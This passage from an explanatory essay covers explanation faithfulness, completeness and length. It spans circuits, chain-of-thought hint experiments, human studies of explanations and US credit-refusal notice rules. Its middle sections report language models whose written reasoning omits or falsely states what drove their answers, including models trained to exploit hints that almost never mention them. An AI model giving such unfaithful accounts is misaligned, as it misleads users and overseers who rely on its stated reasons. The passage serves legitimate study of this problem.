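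Gao and Gao also trained a small transformer, with 3.4 million parameters, from scratch on an artificial version of their labelling task. It needed only one or two readers in its last layer, compared with about ninety in Qwen3-4B. However, the artificial task had only 48 words and 32 labels, and the model had no knowledge of ordinary language to compete with the examples in the prompt. It also did not develop a signal for switching on the reading unless training penalized reading at the wrong time. A small circuit in a simple model may therefore lack parts that a general-purpose model needs.

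Sparse training hasn't solved the problem of templates either. Wu and colleagues hoped that a model with fewer connections would have to use the same circuit for every wording of a task, but they found no strong evidence that it did.

In the lending network, a mild preference for fewer parts would remove unit B without changing any score, and the circuit with unit A would then be complete. A stronger preference could also remove the unit for low income, which would change scores but no decisions. Removing any other part would change who gets a loan.

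## Reasoning that language models write out

Testing a circuit requires access to a network's internal parts, but a language model can also write an account of its reasoning that anyone can read. Researchers call the text a model writes before its answer a *chain-of-thought*. The model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the text can serve as scratch paper. "Reasoning models" are language models that developers have trained to write long chains-of-thought.

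A language model may attribute a loan refusal to a missed payment and a short credit history. This explanation is short, easy to read and persuasive, because lenders do care about these facts, but it may be unfaithful. The model learned from human text and from rewards for good answers, neither of which requires it to report what determined a particular answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that sentences in a chain of thought are generally there because they do something useful, and mentioning an influence may not be useful.

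### Hints that change the answer

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found a way to detect when a model's written reasoning omits something that influenced its answer. According to *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023), they added a cue to multiple-choice questions, such as a suggested answer or a set of worked examples whose answer was always (A). If the cue changed the model's answer and the reasoning didn't mention it, they judged the reasoning unfaithful. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran this test on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, 1% of the texts from LLaMA 2-7b passed, compared with 38% for the version trained for chat.

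Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in those tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment on twelve models that anyone can download:

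1. Each model answers 498 questions without a hint.
2. It answers them again with each of the six hints, which all point to the same wrong answer.
3. If the answer switches to the hinted one, the hint counts as having influenced the model.
4. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judges whether the text relies on the hint to reach the answer.

The hints changed 10,276 answers, and by this judge's count the texts acknowledged them 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with a model's size. Young also used a second method, which searched for keywords and left the unclear cases to a vote of three other models:

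| What the hint tells the model | Acknowledged, Claude judge | Acknowledged, keywords and vote |
|---|---|---|
| it gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| a Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| tags in the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| the automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| this answer comes from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

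(The sixth hint only moves the wrong answer to the top of the list, and it changed few answers.)

The professor hint ranks second from bottom by one method and first by the other. In a companion paper, Young (2026) concludes that faithfulness isn't an objective, measurable property of a model. But the two methods count different things, because a text can contain the word "professor" without relying on the professor's opinion. It seems enough to draw the milder conclusion that a percentage means little until we know which of the two it counts.

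This may also partly explain why Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 where Anthropic had found 39%, although Young's hints were more explicit too. When researchers later repeated Anthropic's experiment, an older judge model gave DeepSeek-R1 a score close to the original, while a newer judge gave the same texts a much higher score.

The study tested thirty models, including Claude, GPT and Gemini models from 2026, and all of them still followed some wrong hints. The GPT-5.6 models were among the most likely to follow wrong hints, but they rarely mentioned them in their reasoning. Some mentions may be missing because outsiders can read only a summary of the newest models' reasoning. All thirty models mentioned a hint more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

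Many users see only the final answer. In Young's experiment, a rough keyword count found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but the gap could also arise because a final answer is much shorter than the reasoning and leaves out most of it. Showing suppression would require evidence that answers omit hints more often than they omit other reasons.

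### The case that an omission is not a falsehood

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint experiments confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A transformer's computation is spread over many parts working in parallel, but its text is a single sequence of words, so the text can only be a compressed and selective account of the computation. Everything in a text that leaves out the hint could still be true.

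They gave five models three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, and black squares next to the suggested answer. They then took the texts that didn't mention the hint and replaced each one with three dots. If the answer changed, they counted the text as faithful, because the model had been using it. For the professor hint on one set of science questions, four of the models did as follows:

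| Model | Answers changed by the hint | Texts that omit the hint | Of those, texts the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b-it | 292 | 233 | 34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54 | 54 | 16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 174 | 120 | 15 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 84 | 55 | 31 |

(The fifth model often wrote empty texts after a hint.)

Another test makes a model unlearn one reasoning step at a time and checks whether this changes the answer it gives when it writes no reasoning. For every hint and set of questions, unlearning at least one step changed the answer in at least half of the Llama-3.2-3B texts that the researchers could test. For gemma-3-4b-it with the professor hint, the share was 34% on one set of questions and 0% on another.

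Next, they asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. Of *n* texts that lead to the hinted answer, let *c* be the number that mention the hint. The chance that a random *k* of them include at least one mention is

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* texts from *n*. If 2 of 16 texts mention the hint, faithful@1 is 12.5% and faithful@8 is 77%. With the professor hint, gemma-3-4b-it reached nearly 90% at *k* = 16. With the other two hints, the smaller models' scores hardly rose.

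Finally, they separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the text. Let *x* be the question and *c* the text the model writes for it, let *x*ₕ and *c*ₕ be the versions with the hint, and let *p* be the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = average of *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = average of *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

Suppose the probability is 10% without the hint, 40% if we add the hint but keep the old text, and 30% if we remove the hint but keep the text it led to. The direct effect is then 30 percentage points and the indirect effect is 20. For the three smaller models, the professor hint had a clear indirect effect on every set of questions, even though the texts didn't mention the hint. The metadata hint mostly worked directly, while the black squares mostly worked through the text.

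### What the experiments establish

Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a hint doesn't make a text false. Kulesza and colleagues drew the same distinction, between completeness and soundness. Zaman and Srivastava's experiments also show that many of these texts affect the model's answer rather than being added after the model has settled on one. But a text can affect an answer without truthfully describing how the model reached it. For example, if the hint leads a model to write a bad argument, and that argument leads it to the hinted answer, the text passes the three-dots test and has an indirect effect.

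In some of the paper's examples, the reasoning that the model wrote after a hint contained factual errors. One text treated an "electrical path" as a physical path that nothing may block, and another skipped correct options that the model had considered when there was no hint. A reader would think the model had reached its conclusion through this reasoning, although the answer suggested by the hint had shaped it.

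The faithful@*k* score can never fall as *k* grows, and it would rise even if mentions were random. Its steady rise under repeated sampling is therefore weaker evidence than Zaman and Srivastava suggest when they argue that it fits incomplete reporting but not faithfulness that occurs at random. On another set of science questions, gemma-3-4b-it mentioned the professor hint in 17% of the relevant texts and the metadata hint in 0.4%. If each new text had the same independent chance of a mention, a set of 16 would include at least one mention of the professor hint 95% of the time and of the metadata hint 7% of the time. The steep curve for the professor hint and the flat curve for the metadata hint therefore don't need separate explanations.

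The judge's errors are another problem. In a check against 100 human labels, only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real, and it flagged only 31% of the real ones. It also flagged a mention in 11% of the texts that had none. If those errors were independent, 16 texts without a mention would produce at least one false flag 84% of the time. The flat curves suggest that false flags were rarer for the other hints. The three-dots and unlearning results are more reliable, because they hardly changed when the researchers kept only texts without any of the hint's words.

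Compression also doesn't explain why, in Anthropic's study, the texts that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it. A model that wrote several paragraphs could have included a brief mention of the professor in the hint.

### When an omission becomes a falsehood

An omission becomes a falsehood when the text presents other reasons as decisive. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The researchers asked a model to pick two shows from a list of fourteen and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* all 30 times, and its reasoning gave the show's popularity as the reason. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it only 4 times out of 30. That is about as often as it would appear if two shows were picked at random, so there is little sign that its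 popularity mattered.

Another of their examples is closer to a pure omission. A user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator, but the model wrote about a peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. In 27 of the 30, the reasoning contained nothing about how to portray Wilson. When an invented name replaced Wilson's, the peace-seeking character appeared only 3 times. The model's knowledge of the real Wilson had evidently overridden the request, but the reasoning contained no false account of this.

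In a hint experiment, the model gives a different answer when the hint is removed, even though the other facts in the question stay the same. Those facts were therefore not enough to produce the hinted answer. Written reasoning that works through only those facts is incomplete, and any statement in it that they settled the answer is false.

A text can also include every step and still be false about where the steps came from. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives an invented example in which a model receives the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This fails METR's strict standard, which requires the text to acknowledge the clue, but passes a relaxed one, which also accepts a text that shows every major step. The relaxed standard makes sense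 for monitoring what a model computes, but it is a poor one for finding out why the model answered 23.

METR found that the clues models fail to mention are mostly those they can use without writing out any steps. In 21,272 runs with clues too complicated for that, it found only three cases where the written reasoning plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. This is reassuring about complicated plans but not about simple influences. A model could follow a loan officer's note in the file recommending refusal, or react to the applicant's name, without writing anything about it.

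Whether the text was incomplete or false makes little difference to an applicant who needed to know about the note. Either way, they may spend months repairing their credit history instead of contesting the note. The distinction matters more to a developer, who might fix an incomplete text by asking for more detail but can't fix a false one that way.

Models often fail to report what influenced an answer even when asked directly. Karvonen and colleagues asked models to explain answers that a hint had changed. Qwen3-8B cited the hint as a reason in 1% of cases when it was a user's opinion about a personal dispute, and in 9% when it was a cue in a multiple-choice question. After training on explanations of its own behaviour, it cited the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the answer, but also in 82% of the cases where it hadn't. A test that counted only mentions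 would score this as a huge improvement, although the model had mostly replaced omissions with false reports of influence.

### Outputs that agree with each other

Parcalabescu and Frank raise the more basic objection that these tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together, because they change the model's input or the text it has written and check what it writes next. A faithful explanation should pass, but passing doesn't show that an explanation is faithful.

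They ran several such tests on eleven models. Here are two of the models on the questions about whether one sentence follows from another:

| Test | What counts as passing | LLaMA 2-7b | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| insert words into the question | the answer stays the same, or the explanation mentions the words | 65% | 58% |
| suggest an answer | the answer stays the same, or the text mentions the suggestion | 1% | 100% |
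| cut the reasoning short | the answer changes | 53% | 0% |
| add a mistake to the reasoning | the answer changes | 58% | 0% |
| reword the reasoning | the answer stays the same | 47% | 100% |

GPT-2, a much weaker model, gets perfect scores on two tests and zero on two others because the changes don't affect its answers. It answered only 37% of the questions correctly, while guessing would get 33%. It scored 100% because the suggestion never changed its answers, so the score doesn't show that it reported its reasons well.

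A capable model could pass for a different reason. Suppose the lender's model refuses people who have a missed payment and a short history, and ignores debt, but always writes "high debt and a short history". If the applicants with high debt are exactly those who have missed a payment, the model's explanations match its decisions for every real applicant. We could expose the false reason by changing only the debt.

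Other false reports would go undetected under any such change. The model might have memorised the decisions for all sixteen kinds of applicant, but write that it added up points and compared the total with 50. The text would then match the decision for every possible input but misdescribe how the model decides. This matters if we treat the text as a record of the model's reasoning, though not if we only want to know which facts affect the decision.

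Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure called CC-SHAP, which compares how much each input word contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the words of the explanation. It estimates both sets of contributions using Shapley values, converts each set into shares of its total, and takes the cosine between the two lists, which is 1 if they are proportional and −1 if they are opposite.

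For example, suppose the shares for the refusal are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, in the usual order. If the explanation depends equally on the missed payment and the short history, and on nothing else, its shares are 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0, and CC-SHAP is 0.80. Most of the models' actual scores were between −0.2 and 0.2, so the input words that influenced the answer were often not the ones that influenced the explanation.

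CC-SHAP doesn't measure whether an explanation is true, and Parcalabescu and Frank don't claim that it does. It compares how parts of the input influence the model's answer and its explanation, without checking what the explanation means. The contradictory explanations "your high debt counted in your favour" and "your high debt counted against you" can depend equally on the debt.

### Predicting the model from its text

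If an explanation is informative, it should help a reader predict what the model will do in other cases. Researchers call this *simulatability*. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) measures it in two phases. A predictor, which can be a person or another model, first sees the original question, the model's answer and a changed question, and guesses the model's answer to the changed one. It then guesses again with the explanation added:

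gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The first phase is necessary because a good predictor can often guess the answer anyway. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) also warn their predictor that the model makes mistakes, so that the predictor doesn't work out the correct answer and assume the model will give it.

A false explanation can produce a high gain. "We refuse anyone with a short credit history" misstates the lending rule but correctly predicts most of its decisions. A true explanation can also make predictions worse. An applicant given a partial list of reasons may think it is complete and expect to get the loan after paying the missed payment. The score therefore depends heavily on which changes the researcher asks about. For these reasons, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*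 (2026) uses simulatability to measure how useful an explanation is.

Karvonen and colleagues tested it on odd behaviour found in ordinary conversations. In one case, a model misstated the range of a small computer function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. "The names misled the model" is a good explanation by this standard because it predicts the effect of renaming.

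The models' own explanations did much worse. They didn't improve the predictions of five predictor models of varying ability. After the training on explanations, the models' explanations helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones, because they contained confident but often wrong claims about what would change the behaviour. Other research has found that models' explanations do help when they classify data in tables, which is closer to a lending decision. Results from hint experiments may not carry over either. Karvonen and colleagues report that a training method of Hase and Potts gained 35 points in those experiments but only 2 on more general questions.

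### Looking inside the model

A model's written explanation might deserve more trust if the model had access to information about its own workings that outsiders lack. Karvonen and colleagues looked for such an advantage by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own and each other's behaviour. Both improved, but neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after the same training. They seem to have learned about themselves from examples, as an outsider would.

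Researchers can instead compare the text with the model's internal activity. Zaman and Srivastava translated the output of attention heads into the words it most favoured, and looked at texts that never mentioned the professor. Words related to the hint still appeared in the translated output, often near the word "answer", after words such as "however", and at the start of numbered steps. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, turned the internal activity behind each token of the reasoning into words, and trained a classifier on the resulting text to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful.

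Finding a hint in a model's internal activity shows that the information was present, but not that it changed the answer. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor access to three tools that describe this activity, and none improved its predictions. The descriptions usually covered both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. For changes that affected the behaviour, one tool's output included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

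The predictor was allowed only to read the activity, because changing it would have come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. A developer can also change the activity. If the lender's model wrote that it had refused the applicant for a short credit history, the developer could suppress the internal signal for the loan officer's note and run the model again. If the model then granted the loan, the short history had not been enough for the refusal, even though the model gave it as the reason.

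## How short and complete explanations affect their readers

An explanation can be faithful, complete and short without helping its reader. Experiments with people can show whether it helps, but they measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether readers like the explanation, whether they understand the model, and whether they make better decisions. Ratings of satisfaction, trust and "perceived understanding" are measures of liking, because they record what people think of the explanation. Researchers can test understanding by asking people to predict what the model will do, and test decisions by checking whether people do better at a task, such as rejecting the model's answer when it is wrong.

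A refused applicant might like a letter because it is brief, but misunderstand the model because the letter leaves out the debt. They might then make the bad decision to spend their savings on clearing only the missed payment.

### Four versions of a music recommender

Kulesza and colleagues used their music recommender to measure liking and understanding. Their 17 participants, none with a background in computer science, each named five artists and then listened to up to eight songs that the system picked. Paper sheets explained the choices, and after each song a researcher asked why the participant thought the system had recommended it.

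Each person received one of four versions, which varied in soundness (roughly, faithfulness) and completeness:

| Version | Explanation of each song | Similar listeners shown | System's confidence | Overview of the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high soundness, high completeness | a sample of the hundred decision trees | 15 | yes | yes |
| medium soundness, medium completeness | one tree that imitates the hundred | 10 | yes | no |
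| high soundness, low completeness | a sample of the hundred decision trees | 5 | no | no |
| low soundness, high completeness | a tree with a single feature | 15 | yes | yes |

All four versions also listed every song feature that the system could use.

The researchers scored understanding by subtracting each person's incorrect statements about the system from their correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. The fullest version produced three of the top four scores, and most people with the medium version scored near the bottom. The version with high soundness and low completeness also did badly. The researchers had expected the fullest version to overload people and the medium one to work best.

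The oversimplified version, which used one-feature trees, had the second-highest average score. Its readers were more than three times as positive about the benefits of the explanations, relative to the effort, as readers of the two less complete versions. But they gave the three lowest trust ratings. One of them couldn't understand why loudness kept appearing in the explanations. This distrust was justified, since the system used more than one feature to choose songs.

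With only 17 participants, five in one group and four in each of the other three, the study can't establish much. If the versions made no difference, some group would still take at least three of the top four places about 12% of the time. Luck is a less likely explanation for the trust ratings, because the three lowest would all fall in one group by chance only about 3% of the time.

The scoring may also favour fuller explanations, because they give people more correct things to repeat. The more complete versions added several kinds of information at once, so we can't be sure which kind helped. Information about the system's confidence probably didn't, since only two participants mentioned it.

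Kulesza and colleagues suggest that the complicated song sheets distracted people from everything else. Their evidence is that people with high-soundness versions looked at the overview of the process about half as often as people with the oversimplified version (0.8 times versus 1.4). However, half of the people with high-soundness versions never received the overview, which could explain the whole difference.

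### Visible details and missed mistakes

Much larger experiments give less reason to favour detail. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four pre-registered experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. They saw either the model's formula or only its predictions. The two-fact formula was $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000.

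In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the short formula predicted the model's output best. Their advantage was about 0.9 standard deviations, judging from the reported test statistics. People who saw the eight-fact formula predicted it worst, behind even those who saw no formula.

Better understanding didn't lead to better decisions. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so following it closely would have helped them. People with the short formula reported slightly more confidence in their model than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-fact model, but they didn't follow its predictions any more closely.

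The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The short formula prices it at about $1.5 million because it adds value for every bathroom, however few people could live there. Participants who could see a formula corrected this mistake by about $37,000 less (0.19 standard deviations) than those who couldn't. When 750 other people did the same task with prices cut to a tenth, the difference was 0.34 standard deviations. Whether people could see the formula mattered more than how many facts it contained.

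Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people were too overloaded with numbers to notice the odd apartment. In their third experiment, participants priced every apartment before they saw the model, and seeing its formula no longer made them worse at correcting it. In the fourth, some participants were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula still made unwarned participants worse at correcting the model, but it had no detectable harmful effect on those who saw the warning. This fits overload, although the warning could have helped for other reasons, such as hinting that the price was wrong.

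Both the eight-fact formula and the short one were complete, because the simpler model used only two facts. The experiments therefore show the benefit of a simple model more than the effect of leaving things out of an explanation. They also show that a true explanation can distract people from the case in front of them. A loan officer working through the lender's point values might not notice that a missed payment on file belongs to someone else with the same name.

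### Lines, concepts and reading time

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, separated several kinds of complexity. They recruited 900 people for six experiments and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions. The participants used sets of if-then rules to answer questions about which foods or medicines would suit imaginary aliens, a subject on which nobody has prior knowledge. Among people who answered correctly, these changes added the following time per question:

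| Change to the rules | Extra seconds, food | Extra seconds, medicine |
|---|---|---|
| one more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| one more item in each line's conclusion | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| one more concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| defining concepts separately instead of spelling them out in the rules | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| one more repetition of a condition | 0.9 | 1.9 |

(The effect of repetition was statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

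None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and had already used practice questions to remove the people most likely to make mistakes. Participants rated the explanations that took longer to use as harder to use. These ratings may partly reflect the pay, since people who finished faster earned more per hour.

Separate definitions slow readers down, which is surprising because they make the individual rules shorter. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier version of this research, found a similar delay of 12 to 15 seconds. An applicant may therefore take longer to read a letter that groups a missed payment and high debt under a defined term, "repayment concerns", than one that says "a missed payment or high debt". A loan officer who reads such letters every day would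 have to learn the term only once.

### Longer text and more confident readers

Length can affect how much people believe a language model's answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated the chance that a model's answers were correct. In the part of the study that varied length, 179 of them saw explanations with a median of 64 to 115 words, short ones of 24 to 34 words, or about nine words stating only the answer and how sure the model was.

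Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a right answer and a wrong one, people who saw long explanations would rate the right one higher 54% of the time, compared with 57% for people who saw only the nine words and 50% for guessing. The models are now very old, but people's reactions to length have probably changed less than the models have.

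Explanations worked better when their wording matched the model's internal confidence, with "I am not sure" for low confidence and "I am sure" for high confidence. People then estimated more accurately how likely the model's answers were to be right, and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because they could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it with a better one.

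Small differences in length may not matter. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) found no clear evidence that the longer of two explanations influenced which product people chose. But the explanations in two of its conditions averaged only 29 and 34 words, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared kinds of explanation that people now meet when they use reasoning models. They assigned 25 high-school graduates to each of five conditions. Every participant judged eight answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment:

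| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | not asked |
| the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| a summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| an argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

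"Helpful" here means the explanation helped the participant understand how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided argument did best on this measure and the full reasoning did worst, even though the full reasoning was the only text the answering model had produced while reaching its answer. A different model had written the one-sided argument afterwards.

Participants liked the summary more than the full reasoning but made fewer correct judgments with it, though the difference in correct judgments may not be real. The effect may depend on the reader. Among participants who said they already knew the answer to a problem, 79% of judgments were correct with the summary and 64% with the full reasoning. Among those who thought they might solve it with more time, 52% were correct with the summary and 62% with the full reasoning.

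In Palod and colleagues' experiment, showing people the full reasoning raised their acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. For full reasoning, then, the figures don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Palod and colleagues recommend giving arguments for and against, the only condition in which people accepted clearly more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with no explanation. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the 7-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers is about one standard error and could easily be chance. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), an earlier fact-checking experiment, found that contrastive explanations left people less confident than retrieved passages did, whether they were right or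 wrong.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also found that people relied more on an AI's predictions when the predictions came with explanations, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Persuasive explanations made people slower, and fewer of those who read them outperformed the AI.

Other recent studies measure only people's opinions of explanations. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), people strongly preferred written explanations of fake-review detection to highlighted words, with effects of 1.27 standard deviations for satisfaction and 1.19 for trust. "Decision support" was also a rating in this comparison, so the result doesn't show that anyone got better at spotting fake reviews. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) gave 128 people a language model's explanations of charts about another model. In their written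 comments, 62.5% reported better understanding, more trust or both. Time spent on the study barely correlated with how well people felt they understood (−0.08), which is a little worrying if understanding takes effort.

### Auditing a decision and planning a change

How much detail an explanation should include depends on what the reader has to do. Suppose a law forbade the lender to use income. An auditor who saw only the three largest Shapley values for the refused applicant would miss the five points for low income and might wrongly conclude that the model obeys the law. The applicant doesn't need to see those points, because they never change a decision.

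Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, tested such differences by comparing four kinds of attribution in tasks about imaginary alien patients: one as faithful as possible, one with few non-zero numbers, one that stayed the same across similar patients, and one that was both short and stable. They first used simulated users to predict which kind would work best for each task. They then recruited 287 people, of whom 156 passed the comprehension checks. Each person studied ten solved examples before answering thirty questions.

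In the auditing task, people had to tell whether a doctor had used a forbidden trait. They did clearly better with the most faithful attributions than with the other three kinds. The trait often had only a small effect, which a shortened attribution could show as zero.

In the what-if task, people had to say whether a patient's risk score would go up or down after a measurement changed. The score followed a broad trend with many small wiggles. A faithful attribution described the nearest wiggle, while a stable one described the trend, which was more useful for predicting the effect of a larger change. People did better with stable attributions than with short ones. However, some people with stable attributions succeeded by ignoring them and working out the pattern from the ten examples, so the attributions may explain only part of the difference.

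The study is also small, with a median of ten people per condition. Only 7 of the 17 differences that the simulation predicted appeared among all participants. Nofshin and colleagues emphasise that 13 appeared among the higher-scoring half of each group, but selecting people by score removes much of the variation that a significance test must account for. It's also unclear whether short attributions helped people predict a diagnosis under time pressure. According to the paper's text, short attributions beat faithful ones in this task, but its table shows no significant difference among all participants.

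Tadesse and colleagues cite these results, and another study in which smoother explanations helped people detect a model's biases, as reasons to let users set the balance themselves. Users who don't yet know what they will need the explanation for may find it difficult to choose a balance.

Advice about which property to give up can also depend on the task. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that if people find a full explanation too much trouble, designers should simplify it by giving up soundness rather than completeness. Subhash and colleagues advise giving loan applicants fewer reasons rather than false ones. Both can be right, because a false reason does much less harm to a music listener than to a loan applicant.

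### Whether readers notice what is missing

A short explanation does less harm if its readers know that it is partial. Kulesza and colleagues asked participants separately whether the explanations were accurate and whether they included all the important information. The two ratings differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. People who received accurate but incomplete explanations rightly rated them slightly more accurate than complete, but people who received complete but inaccurate explanations did the same.

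Participants also suspected gaps that didn't exist. All of them assumed at some point that the system used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though a sheet listed all its inputs. One person had read this sheet several times before asking whether the system considered lyrics. The fullest version reduced such doubts. Its readers gave an average rating of 18 out of 21 when asked whether the explanations included every important detail, compared with 13 for all participants.

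Some of Nofshin and colleagues' participants did notice an omission. One participant, who was shown short attributions, doubted them because they gave the forbidden trait a value of zero even in training examples where the doctor had used it. This person could catch the error only because the training examples came with the correct answers.

A refused applicant has only one letter and one decision to compare, so they have no such chance to notice a missing reason.

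## Reasons given to people refused credit

A refused applicant cannot compare the lender's letter with the model, so the law specifies part of what the letter must contain. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. After a refusal, the lender must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Stating that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score isn't enough, so the lender in our example can't just write "you scored 60 and we refuse at 50", although this is true.

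### The official comments on adverse action notices

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes an official interpretation of Regulation B. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* deals with all three of the properties that pull against each other:

| Property | Official comment |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. |
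| Completeness | The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. |
| Conciseness | There is no set number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. |

The comment on length is only advice, while the other two are duties. A lender with five principal reasons should apparently list all five.

The reasons a lender gives must come from whatever produced the refusal. If a model passes an applicant but a loan officer then refuses them, the lender must take its reasons from the officer's review. If the lender bought a credit score from another company, it can't just repeat the key factors behind that score, since those factors explain the score rather than the refusal.

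However, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It must disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" if that was an actual reason, even if the applicant can't see what a car's age has to do with repaying a loan. The notice has to be faithful, but it doesn't have to be plausible or teach the applicant how the model works.

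The comments describe two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose which reasons to give for a refusal. The lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among applicants who only just qualified, or among all applicants, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. Lenders may also use other methods that give substantially similar results.

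These methods need a separate score for each factor, so for the lending model we have to treat the missed payment and the high debt as one "repayment" factor worth 30 points. High scores are bad in this model, so we look for an excess instead of a shortfall. The applicants who only just qualify all score 45, including 30 points for repayment and 5 for low income. Compared with them, the refused applicant has 15 extra points for the short history and no excess for any other factor. If all sixteen kinds of applicant are equally common, the refused applicant's excess over the average is 7.5 points for repayment, 7.5 for the short history and 2.5 for low income.

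The first method therefore produces one reason, and the second produces two that tie for first place. Both methods are official examples, so the law gives the lender some freedom to choose which true reasons to give.

### The withdrawn guidance on complex algorithms

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB concluded that lenders whose models were too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal still had to give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own models was no defence. In a footnote, it added that lenders using explanation methods that approximate a model after training had to be able to validate the approximation, and warned that this might be impossible for less interpretable models.

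The CFPB withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, along with a 2023 circular on using its sample forms properly. According to the Federal Register notice (2025), the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", and the CFPB will not prioritise enforcing the withdrawn guidance while reviewing it. The CFPB says in the notice that many guidance documents went beyond the law, but it does not object specifically to either circular.

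As Shanklin and colleagues point out, the statute and the official comments still apply after the withdrawal, so a lender that uses a neural network must still give its applicants accurate reasons. But the withdrawal removed the agency's explicit statement that complexity is no excuse, and with it some of the pressure to comply.

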